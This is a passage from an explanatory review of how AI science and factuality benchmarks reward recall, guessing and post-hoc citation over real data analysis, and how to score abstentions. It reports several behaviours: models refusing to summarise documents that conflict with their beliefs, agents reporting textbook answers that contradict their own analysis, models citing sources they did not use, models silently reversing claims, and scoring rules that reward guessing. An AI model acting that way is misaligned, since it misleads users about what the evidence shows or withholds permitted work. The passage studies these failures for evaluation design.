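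Withdrawals need a different fix, which is to let the agents abstain. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs and never on the original data. Credit after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. Sonnet had earlier reported that the gene TMPRSS2 was absent from a file, then answered from what it called prior knowledge. With the new option, it abstained on the same file. Some of the earlier failures therefore came from a format that forced the agents to pick an answer. The option did little for flips, where the data do support an answer.

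Each agent also had to state how well the data supported its answer. After a flip, agents claimed full support in 84% of the runs where they followed the data, compared with 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer. A benchmark could collect this statement with almost no extra work.

### When distrusting the data is reasonable

Zhang and Li's flips are deliberate errors. A biologist would be right to suspect a file in which PAX7 marks endothelial cells, so an agent that keeps the textbook answer may be showing good judgment.

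Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gives the standard rule for weighing evidence against a prior belief. For data $D$, a familiar explanation $F$ and an unfamiliar one $U$,

$$\log \frac{P(U \mid D)}{P(F \mid D)} = \log \frac{P(D \mid U)}{P(D \mid F)} + \log \frac{P(U)}{P(F)}$$

The last term is the prior belief, and the term before it is the strength of the evidence. Suppose a scientist initially considers a familiar explanation 1,000 times as likely as an unfamiliar one. If the data are 100 times as probable under the unfamiliar explanation, the familiar one is still ten times as likely, and the scientist is right to keep it. If the data are 100,000 times as probable under the unfamiliar explanation, it is now 100 times as likely as the familiar one.

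A flipped file with thousands of cells is overwhelming evidence if its labels are right, so whether to trust it depends on how likely the labels are to be wrong. An agent can't always tell, but it can report what the file shows and say that it suspects a mistake. Sonnet did this when Zhang and Li moved the expression of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, from rods to cones. It reported a level of about 55 in cones and 0.8 in rods, wrote that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" from known biology. That explanation gives a reader all the necessary information, but EGA scores it zero, the same as a run in which the agent mentions none of this.

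Zhang and Li have two replies. First, in most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict with the data. This is the stronger reply, since a user can't benefit from a suspicion the agent doesn't report. However, the agent claimed full support from the data in only 13% of those runs, so in most it gave at least a faint warning. Second, agents followed flips that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only 67% of the time, compared with 61% for all flips. Suspicion of impossible biology can't explain the remaining third. But the 67% figure comes from only a few questions, and one of them has a different answer under another defensible analysis. Across the full set, two questions have such alternatives, and excluding them raises the overall rate from 61% to 65%.

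The experiment with hidden names doesn't distinguish between the two readings. An agent needs to recognise a gene both to recall its textbook role and to notice that the data contradict that role, so hiding the name would prevent justified suspicion as well as reliance on recall despite the data.

The wording of some questions is also a problem. The tendon question asks which marker "was used", and editing the file doesn't change what the researchers used. An agent could therefore reasonably answer PECAM1 whatever the file contains. Asking instead which gene marks endothelial cells most strongly in this file would make the correct answer depend on the data.

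Chauhan's own experiment has a clearer case of an agent setting aside its analysis. Claude Code received measurements from simulated worlds whose physical laws differed slightly from the real ones. In one, drag grew with speed to the power 1.6 instead of in direct proportion. The agent's fit gave an exponent of about 1.54, but it reported the familiar law with an exponent of 1 because that was simpler. The reported law still predicted new data well enough to pass. In the altered-gravity world, the agent found the unfamiliar exponent in four of five runs. The study was unfinished, with 22 of 60 planned runs graded and only two of those from worlds with ordinary laws, so it can't show how often the agent reports a familiar law over the one its data support.

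Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a larger study, posted in April 2026, in which researchers labelled each step of 619 reasoning tasks. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and used contradictory evidence to change their output in 26%. The tasks didn't depend on planted errors, which answers part of the objection. But the labels describe what agents wrote and did in single runs, so they can't establish what determined the answers.

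Zhang and Li's study is small because they built and checked every edit by hand. With 18 questions, the 95% interval for flip-following is 39% to 80% for Opus and 52% to 91% for Haiku. They tested no open-weight models on these questions, and no people checked the judges. The drop from 95% accuracy to 41% EGA is too large to be explained by sampling error, but part of it comes from the forced choice and EGA's strictness about elimination. We do not know how far the result extends to open-ended questions.

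### Citations attached after the answer

The same method works for documents. A model can write an answer from memory and then look for a passage to cite, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls post-rationalisation. That paper introduced a test for it using Command R+, a model from 2024. The researchers copied a few words from the model's answer, pasted them at the end of a document it had not cited, and asked the question again. The added words should not have changed the citations if the model was citing the document it had used. When the copied words reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document in 57% of cases if the document was relevant to the question and 12% if it was random.

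In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the pasted words. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

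About one citation in seven moved to the altered passage on two of the three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 9% on the third set and 3% on questions based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other groups had trained to search and answer correctly did no better, though the experiment could have missed improvements smaller than about 7 percentage points.

In one variant, the researchers pasted the words into a document that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited that document somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases with the pasted words and in 100% without them. The control was essential here because, without it, the 79% to 90% could be mistaken for an effect of the pasted words.

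Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of their main result. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, that passage states part of the claim, and the model may just be following an instruction to cite the passages provided. The test shows that citations respond to surface wording, but it doesn't establish that the answer came from memory.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) avoid this ambiguity by taking a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a year, and replacing it with a false one everywhere in the passages. They then ask the question again. A model that repeats the original value must have remembered it, because no passage still contains it. Removing a document, as Faizan and Alharthi did, is a weaker test. Abbas and colleagues found that methods based on removal separated remembered claims from the rest only slightly better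 than chance.

Across six small models, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited a source for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as for claims taken from the passages, so a citation did not indicate that the model had used the source.

The first version of the experiment changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this leak, which was similar to the file name that gave away Zhang and Li's swap, roughly halved the measured rates. The rates also depended on the size of the false change. Qwen2.5-7B gave 4.6% of its answers from memory when the false year was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Because the model answered from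 memory more often when the edit was implausible, no single rate describes a model.

In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, gave both the year in the passage and the year it had learned in training, and added that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models almost never did this. Such answers are more useful because, like Sonnet's remark about RHO, they let the reader see the conflict.

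Abbas and colleagues also report that automatic support checks could not pick out the remembered claims. They consider this inherent to the problem, because a model that answers from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument is sound for ordinary documents, where the cited passage confirms the claim, but less convincing for their edited ones, where the passage contradicts it. A careful reader would have caught those contradictions, so the failure there reflects the small checking models they used more than the problem itself.

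Van Dort and Heuss make a sound case for looking inside the model when there is only a single run. Two runs with different facts in the document can show that the answer depends on the document, although a model that used a passage the first time might still not use an edited version of it.

### Supplied text that contradicts training

Earlier studies disagreed about how readily models give up what they learned in training. In a 2021 study, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it, while in a 2024 study they followed the passage about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to the quality of the passages. The first study swapped names but left the rest of the text describing the original person, whereas the second used fluent passages written to support the false answer. This explanation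 is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it directly.

It may also apply to edited datasets. Swapping PECAM1 with PAX7 leaves every other endothelial gene unchanged, so an agent that looks further will find the data inconsistent.

Jeripity Venkata's experiments varied the situation instead. They used questions about films, books and people, each with a sentence giving a false answer, such as the wrong director for an obscure film. The table shows how often two models adopted the false answer:

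| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees the false sentence and the question | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| The model has already answered from memory, then sees the sentence | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| The instructions tell it to use its own knowledge | 7.6% | 6.1% |

The last row comes from a smaller set of 100 questions. When the instructions said to use only the document, both models followed the document every time. Once a model had committed to an answer, whether it changed that answer also depended on how well known the fact was. Claude changed its answer on 95% of the most obscure facts and 72% of the most famous.

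These models almost always gave answers that matched a single false sentence, while the answers from Zhang and Li's agents matched only 61% of flipped datasets. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differ. One likely reason for the gap is that a sentence states its answer, whereas an agent has to interpret a dataset, and its prior assumptions can affect that interpretation. A model that passes a test with contradictory sentences may still fail one with contradictory data.

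Because the instructions make a difference, a question should also specify where its answer should come from. The VELN2 question does this with the words "in this dataset". Without those words, a grader can't tell whether an agent ignored the file or thought the user wanted the accepted answer.

Even with clear instructions, a model may misreport claims that conflict with its beliefs. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in whether a claim matched the model's beliefs or conflicted with them. A summary should report the claim as written in either case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 66.7% of the conflicting claims, 32 percentage points below its rate for the matching ones. Many of the documents contained medical misinformation or social prejudice, which models are trained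 to resist. On topics where models hold no firm belief, such as open scientific questions, every model reported at least 86.6% of the conflicting claims faithfully.

The models also failed in different ways. On the sensitive topics, Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the conflicting documents and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. One version of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, silently reversed the claim in 46.9%. Readers can see a refusal and go to the source, but they can catch a reversed claim only by comparing the summary with the document.

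## How benchmarks reward recall, and designs that prevent it

Zhang and Li's Claude agents answered 83% of the questions correctly without any data and 95% with it. They could do so well without data because the questions asked about published findings, described the studies and offered a short list of options. Each of these features helps a model trained on the scientific literature pick the expected answer.

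### Where the credit comes from

Benchmark authors need answers they can trust, so they usually take them from published papers, which models also train on. To limit this overlap, *HeurekaBench*, a set of questions about single-cell data, draws on papers from 2024 and 2025, but it describes this as only a partial safeguard. This protection also weakens as newer models train on more recent text.

Even a few details about the tissue and donors in a question may reveal which study it is based on. Zhang and Li found that models identified one study even with its gene names hidden. Benchmark designers can't always leave such details out. *DiscoveryBench* (2024), an early benchmark with 264 tasks from published research, supplies background knowledge with its datasets, and some of its tasks, such as those in archaeology, depend on it.

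Multiple-choice questions let a model rule out options. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They combined the options from several questions on the same passage or topic into one list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. A model's score should fall only if it had relied on ruling out weak options. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.7% to 81.2% and Gemma 4 26B from 51.1% to 37.6%. The longer list doesn't seem to be the cause, because on a reading test every text model did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice when the extra options were unrelated to the questions. The method needs groups of related questions, and someone has to check that no option correctly answers two of them.

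Models can also get credit for recall whenever the data agree with the textbook. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in a melanoma task that asks which immune cells react most strongly to the tumour. Many papers associate the proteins CD39 and PD-1 with T cells that have been fighting a tumour, and models tended to choose cells rich in those proteins. The data supported a different answer, which depended on which T cells were physically attached to other cells and which had multiplied.

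In physics and chemistry, a model may recall a formula or compound and then check that it fits the information in the question. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was common in both subjects. It is easy to mistake for analysis because the model uses the information, but only to confirm an answer it already had. Unless the model rules out other candidates that would also fit, the check adds little support for the answer.

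### Computing and reading a no-data baseline

To compute a no-data baseline, a tester gives the model the question, the options and any background, withholds the data, and grades the answers as usual. The prompt should tell the model to guess if necessary, because refusals would make the baseline too low. Zhang and Li call the difference between the scores with and without data the "evidence gain". It was 12 percentage points for their Claude agents.

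A high baseline limits what a benchmark can measure. If a model scores 83% without the data, even a flawless analysis can add only 17 points, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish an excellent analyst from a mediocre one. The evidence gain can also understate the share of answers that came from the data, because an agent may properly analyse a file for a question it could have answered from memory. The Claude agents' evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%, while their evidence gain was 12 points.

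Testers often compare the baseline with chance, which is 25% for four options. This can mislead when a model favours one position in the list. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, corrects for such habits. Let $q_j$ be the share of questions on which the model picks position $j$, and $g_j$ the share on which the correct answer is in that position. A model that ignored the content of the options would be expected to score

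$$h = \sum_{j} q_j \, g_j$$

and the part of its score that needs explaining is the excess over $h$. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 0.292 on a set of legal questions when it saw only the options. It chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. The habit alone accounts for 0.287, which leaves an excess of only 0.005.

A more direct method moves the correct option to each of the four positions in turn and measures accuracy at each. If a model's choices don't depend on the content, the four accuracies must add up to 1, however strong its position preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.122 when the correct option came first and 0.650 when it came last, so it strongly favored later positions. Its four scores added up to 1.427, an average of 0.357, so it was also using information from the options. This method doesn't require estimating the position preference, but it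 takes four times as many runs.

### The filtered law exam

One possible remedy is to delete the questions that a model can answer without the evidence. Ovcharov tried this on 11,990 questions that Ukraine's commission for judges had published for appeal court candidates. The test was stricter than a no-data baseline because it showed the model only the four answer options, without the question. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options in eight random orders and removed the questions it got right five or more times. This left 8,128 questions, on which Haiku scored 0.204, below chance.

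Other models then took the filtered set with the questions still hidden:

| Model | Score from options alone | Expected from position habit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.515 | 0.250 | +0.265 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.493 | 0.253 | +0.240 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | 0.244 | +0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.320 | 0.238 | +0.081 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.292 | 0.287 | +0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, used as the filter | 0.204 | 0.247 | −0.043 |

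GPT-5.6 chose the right answer to more than half of the questions without seeing them. Thirteen other models scored within about 0.03 of the score expected from their answering habits, so the filter worked for weaker models but not for the strongest.

In one question about what a child under 14 may legally do alone, the correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". Only the correct option matches the wording of the Civil Code, so a model that has memorised that wording can pick the right answer without seeing the question.

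The models could instead have memorised the exam, which has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov tested this by asking models to reproduce a hidden wrong option, which they couldn't work out from the law because an examiner had invented it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the exam. But on those questions they were no better than on the others at picking the right answer from the options alone. General knowledge of the law therefore explains the scores better than memory of the exam, though Ovcharov had no equally strong model trained before July 2024 for a conclusive comparison.

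Rewriting the wrong options didn't work either. When Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet's score when shown only the options fell from 0.386 to 0.168. A score that far below chance also indicates a leak, because a model could do better by avoiding the option that looks best. A dataset benchmark whose answers always contradicted the textbook would have the same problem, since a model could learn to reject the familiar answer.

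Options give away less about the answer when they make sense only alongside the question. LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, has options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 scored 0.228 on it with the question hidden and 0.808 with the question shown. A benchmark on single-cell data could do the same by offering cluster numbers from the file, such as "cluster 4", instead of cell types. The options would then mean nothing to a model that hadn't opened the file, but the question would no longer test whether the model can identify the cluster's cell type.

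This result comes from one exam and one filtering model, so it doesn't prove that every filter will fail. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will remain.

### Controls that keep the real data

*HeurekaBench* filtered its questions using two models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. It dropped multiple-choice questions that both models answered correctly without data, and open-ended questions on which both scored above 3 out of 5. The filter kept multiple-choice questions that only one of the models could answer, and newer models may be able to answer others, as happened with the law exam. Filtering also removes sound questions whose answers match common knowledge, so the remaining set has a higher proportion of surprising results than ordinary research produces.

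*HeurekaBench* also tries to exclude recall through its grading. Its judge gives full credit for a fact only if the answer ties it to numbers or cluster labels from the dataset, so a textbook answer about VELN2 would not get full credit. But the judge sees only the agent's answer and the answer key, so it could accept a made-up mean expression value as evidence of analysis.

According to Zhang and Li, *DiscoveryBench* compares performance with and without data. The comparison requires one extra set of runs, keeps every question, and shows how much of the score depended on the data. It can't show which correct answers came from the data, and it doesn't make the answers harder to guess.

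BAISBench compares agents' scores on real data with their scores on a shuffled copy. The agent still has a file to analyse, so this avoids a weakness of the no-data condition, in which a model may answer differently simply because the data are missing. If an agent scores the same on both versions, the benchmark isn't measuring its use of the data. Like the no-data baseline, this comparison averages over many questions.

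In one of their 21 tasks, Diks and colleagues swapped the labels for single cells and clumps containing tumour cells, but left the gene measurements unchanged. An agent could discover the swap by examining the measurements. Many models instead changed the result back to what biology would lead them to expect, or followed the data part of the way and then overgeneralised. A single swapped task can show that this behaviour occurs, but not how common it is. Withdrawing and flipping the evidence for every question gives a better estimate, but someone has to build and verify each edit.

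Across all 21 tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 25.4% of its runs. Diks and colleagues built wrong options from textbook expectations and kept a published claim only if they could reproduce it from the data. As a result, the grading accepts a narrow set of answers, and they acknowledge that it can reject a valid conclusion they didn't anticipate.

### Generated data

A benchmark can avoid published findings by inventing its data. *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) does this with a program that starts from a random number, called a seed. A small language model generates a fictional research project, its variables and the formulas that connect them. The program then creates folders of data files and calculates the answers from them. A given seed always produces the same project, and if questions leak into training data, Bentham and Srikumar can replace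 them by generating a new project from a different seed.

A question in one fermentation project asks for the median amount of leftover glucose, counting only files from a certain date and acidity and only rows with a certain temperature and range of biomass. No paper contains this number, so a model has to calculate it. Some questions have no answer because the data they need don't exist.

None of the five models tested scored above 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 49.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.7%, and the three open-weight models scored between 24% and 30%. Qwen3 4B, which had generated the projects, scored 26.5%, so generating them gave it no obvious advantage. Both leading models now have successors, so these figures may understate what current systems can do.

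The models' errors show that the benchmark tests finding and selecting data rather than recall. All the models had trouble selecting the right files and rows, and the weaker ones often failed earlier, while navigating the folders. These skills are useful but are only part of scientific analysis. Bentham and Srikumar say the benchmark's strength is control rather than realism, and they warn against treating a high score as evidence of broad scientific competence.

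Generated data don't prevent guessing either. Some questions are about whether a hypothesis holds, and the only allowed answers are "yes", "no" and "not possible". A language model wrote the formulas to be plausible, so another model might guess the direction of an effect from general knowledge. Future models could also learn regularities in how the program builds its projects. A no-data baseline is therefore still useful for generated questions, especially those with few possible answers.

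### Results that are hard to remember

Another approach still uses real studies but asks for results too large to memorise. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents raw data from 20 published studies and asked for 138 files of results, such as tables of gene activity in every sample. A grading program compares each file with the original study's version. A model might remember a paper's conclusion, but it is very unlikely to remember thousands of values in a supplementary table.

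Agents could request web pages, and a language model blocked those that might reveal the answers, including the original paper and its processed data. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the files closely enough to preserve their main biological meaning. Agents did much worse on the largest datasets, with an average score of 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 GB of raw data.

The benchmark has to prescribe the methods because an agent that chose a different but valid method would produce different numbers and fail. It therefore measures how well agents carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one. It is also expensive to run. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, or roughly $11,000 for all 260 attempts. Scores also depend on formatting, and Claude Opus 5 lost marks on three tasks because it laid out some files incorrectly.

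Benchmarks can also prevent recall by using unpublished results. *DiscoveryBench* includes questions about some of the unreported relationships its researchers found in the data while reproducing published analyses. A model can't recall a finding that nobody has written down, though it may still guess one that fits existing knowledge. Reproducing the analyses for one dataset took up to 90 hours, and about 30% of these attempts failed. Unpublished answers also haven't had outside scrutiny, and models may be able to recall them once the benchmark's answers are public.

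People writing questions about scientific literature can ask for a detail that appears only in a paper's full text. Models are less likely to remember such a detail than the main finding in the abstract, just as they recall rare ontology codes less often than common ones. A system is therefore more likely to have to find and read the paper, but the full text may be in its training data, and multiple-choice options can still reveal the answer. *LABBench2* (2026), a set of more than 1,900 biology research tasks, describes the multiple-choice format of its predecessor, LAB-Bench, as a concession that made grading easier.

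Questions that science hasn't answered, such as the open biomedical questions in OpenBioRQ, have no accepted answer for a model to recall. They also have no reliable answer key, so graders have to assess the sources and reasoning instead. Under this kind of grading, a fluent summary of what is already known may score well without contributing anything new.

### Whether recall deserves credit

Some researchers see no reason to remove recall, because knowledge is part of scientific skill. To identify endothelial cells in a new dataset, a biologist needs to know which genes mark them. Diks and colleagues include the existing literature in what analysts use to interpret their measurements, and *DiscoveryBench* expects agents to know which statistical method suits a field. A test that hides every name and removes all context may underrate an agent that would be useful in a laboratory.

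The opposing argument is that if a developer presents a score of 95% as evidence that an agent can analyse data, a scientist will expect similar results on a new dataset. Remembering old findings won't help there, because no one has published the findings from that dataset. Zhang and Li object to counting an answer as data analysis when it would have been the same whatever the data showed, but they don't object to agents having prior knowledge.

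Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for both knowledge of a field, which carries over to new data, and memory of one study's conclusion, which doesn't. An agent uses knowledge well when it identifies the pericytes in lung_cells.h5ad by known marker genes and then calculates their VELN2 expression. If it instead gives the textbook answer, smooth muscle cells, it hasn't done the analysis the task asked for.

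Ren and colleagues turn this distinction into a rule. A solver may cite and apply an established theorem, but may not assert a formula as "known" at the step where the question asks the solver to derive it. Recall counts as a shortcut when it replaces the skill that the question is meant to test. By this rule, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers from eleven models on hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems relied on shortcuts, which included guessing and numerical search as well as recall.

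The rule is hard to apply automatically. In the sample that experts labelled, the panel of judge models missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. About a third of the solutions it flagged were sound, so its verdict on any single answer is weak evidence. Ren and colleagues consider their shortcut rates lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it falsely reported. That holds for the labelled sample, but it may not hold for models that rarely take shortcuts, where false alarms would make up more of the total.

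In another test, models were told to avoid shortcuts and to decline if they couldn't give a rigorous solution. Under the strictest version of this instruction, the accuracy of three strong models fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, but the instruction also prevented some sound solutions, especially in physics.

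Crediting recall makes sense for questions about established knowledge, such as "Which genes mark endothelial cells?", and some benchmarks measure recall on purpose. It also makes some sense for the Ukrainian exam, since a judge should recognise a real legal rule, but picking that rule from a list doesn't show that a model can apply it to the question. When a question asks what a particular file shows, such as "Which cell type in this dataset expresses VELN2 most strongly?", an answer from memory should earn nothing as evidence of analysis, even if it happens to be right.

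Many research questions, such as which drug target to choose, require both new data and earlier findings. A grader can ask for a two-part answer, with one part based only on the data file and the other drawing on outside knowledge and labelling it as such. An agent can then get credit for knowing the literature without that credit hiding a failure to analyse the data.

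## Scoring hedged answers and refusals to answer

An agent that finds nothing useful in its data can still give the textbook answer, express doubt, or decline to answer. Benchmark designers have to decide how to score those replies. Their decision affects the ranking, and also which models developers choose and how they train them.

### Four kinds of uncertain reply

Suppose four models reply to the VELN2 question without sounding sure:

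- "Probably pericytes, but I'm not certain." This is a hedged answer, which commits to a claim and expresses doubt about it.
- "Expression of VELN2 varies among the cells of the vessel wall." This is vague and commits to nothing that the file could refute.
- "I don't know." This is a bare abstention, with no answer and no reason.
- "lung_cells.h5ad has no column for VELN2, so this file can't show which cell type expresses it most." This is a justified abstention, because it explains why the evidence doesn't decide the question.

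When a model gives a reason for not answering, it makes a claim about the evidence, and that claim can be false. The fourth reply is the best possible if someone has deleted the VELN2 column, but it is wrong for the original file. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example. A model was asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in one department. It replied that the show never gives an exact number, but the answer key lists 7.

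Answer C from the lung example names pericytes but adds that nobody could say so with confidence without further study. This doubt is a mistake because the user asked about one file, and averaging its values settles the question. The same caution would be fair if the question were about human lungs in general.

### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

The most widely used scheme for scoring hedged answers and refusals comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that each have one indisputable answer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used a language model to grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is correct if it contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge. It is not attempted if it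 neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it.

SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 of these questions, with corrected answer keys and the same three grades. Its instructions tell the grader to disregard hedging words. If the question is what Barack Obama's children are called, "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct, and a reply that one of them may be named James is incorrect. By this standard, answer C is correct and answer A is not attempted. (Answers that name several candidates need a rule of their own.)

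Vague answers, unexplained abstentions and justified abstentions all count as "not attempted". This does little harm when every question has a known answer. A benchmark that removes evidence from some of its files needs a separate grade for justified abstentions, because they are the correct response when the evidence is missing.

Graders also have trouble telling the three grades apart. Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader assess each response ten times, with its randomness turned up, and read the responses on which it disagreed with itself most. They found four patterns:

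| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| A correct answer with added information | The right governor of Assam, plus the date he left office |
| A number that is nearly right | 180 stars per hour, where the key is 200 |
| A claim that the information is missing or hard to find | "I was unable to find" a footballer of that name |
| A soft refusal or an objection to the question | The reply about *Severance* |

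The grader was inconsistent about whether answers were correct in the first two patterns, and about whether the model had attempted an answer in the other two. To fix this, Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to numerical answer keys, told the grader to judge only the part of a response that answers the question, and gave it examples of more styles of refusal. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the grader can't tell whether the response matches the key.

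Human graders make similar mistakes. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a vital detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Many models sensibly asked which chief the user meant, and the two human raters marked many of those replies incorrect. The raters agreed well (kappa 0.85) because both misapplied the marking scheme in the same way. The researchers later changed 247 grades to abstentions.

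The method used to detect abstentions can greatly change the measured abstention rate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared a language model that judged the content of each reply with a simple rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one model under test, the language-model judge counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while the rule counted 1%.

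### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If a benchmark reports only the share of correct answers, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They argue that such scoring encourages models to guess, much as exams encourage students to bluff. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate an abstention below an answer that contains factual errors. They think separate tests for false statements won't fix this as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

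In a follow-up paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first if only accuracy is scored, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

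In one test, four leading models answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions. Accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

It is harder to show that accuracy scoring has taught models to guess. The proof identifies the best strategy for a test-taker, but a benchmark influences a model only through how its developers use the scores. Evidence from training is more direct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers often makes models' confidence less accurate and leads to more wrong answers in other subjects.

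### The F-score still rewards guessing

SimpleQA's main score tries to account for abstentions. Let $N$ be the number of questions, $A$ the number attempted and $C$ the number correct. The F-score is the harmonic mean of $C/N$, the share of all questions answered correctly, and $C/A$, the share of attempts that are correct:

$$F = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{C}{N} \cdot \frac{C}{A}}{\frac{C}{N} + \frac{C}{A}} = \frac{2C}{N + A}$$

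A model with 40 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 20 abstentions scores 80/180, or 0.44. Suppose it now guesses on one more question, with a chance $q$ of being right. On average the score becomes

$$\frac{2(C + q)}{N + A + 1}$$

which is higher than before whenever $q > C/(N + A)$, or half the F-score. Here the guess pays if its chance of being right exceeds 22%. If the model guesses on all 20 remaining questions with a one in four chance each, it can expect 5 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones, and its F-score rises to 0.45.

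Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the general result that the best cut-off is half the best achievable F-score. Wei and colleagues acknowledged the loophole, noting that guessing raises the F-score when a model is at least 50% sure. The exact threshold is usually much lower, and it is lowest for the weakest models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an F-score of 11.1 out of 100 on SimpleQA Verified, so any guess with more than a 5.6% chance of being right would have raised its score.

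### Penalties and confidence thresholds

A benchmark can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, a model with a chance $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1 - p)L$$

points from answering. This is above zero only when $p > L/(1 + L)$. To make answering pay only above a confidence threshold $t$, the benchmark therefore sets the penalty at

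$$L = \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 requires 3, and a threshold of 0.9 requires 9. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues prints 2 for the 0.75 threshold, an error that the 2026 paper corrects.) The model with 40 right and 40 wrong answers scores 0 with a penalty of 1 and −80 with a penalty of 3.

Two models that Haas and colleagues tested show how much the choice of score matters. The last two columns apply the formula to 100 questions:

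| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | 2.9 | −29.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2 | −41.3 | −179.5 |

The F-score rates them as equals, although Gemini gave about four times as many wrong answers.

Wei and colleagues had already suggested penalizing wrong answers on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty in each question, so that a model can decide whether a guess is worthwhile.

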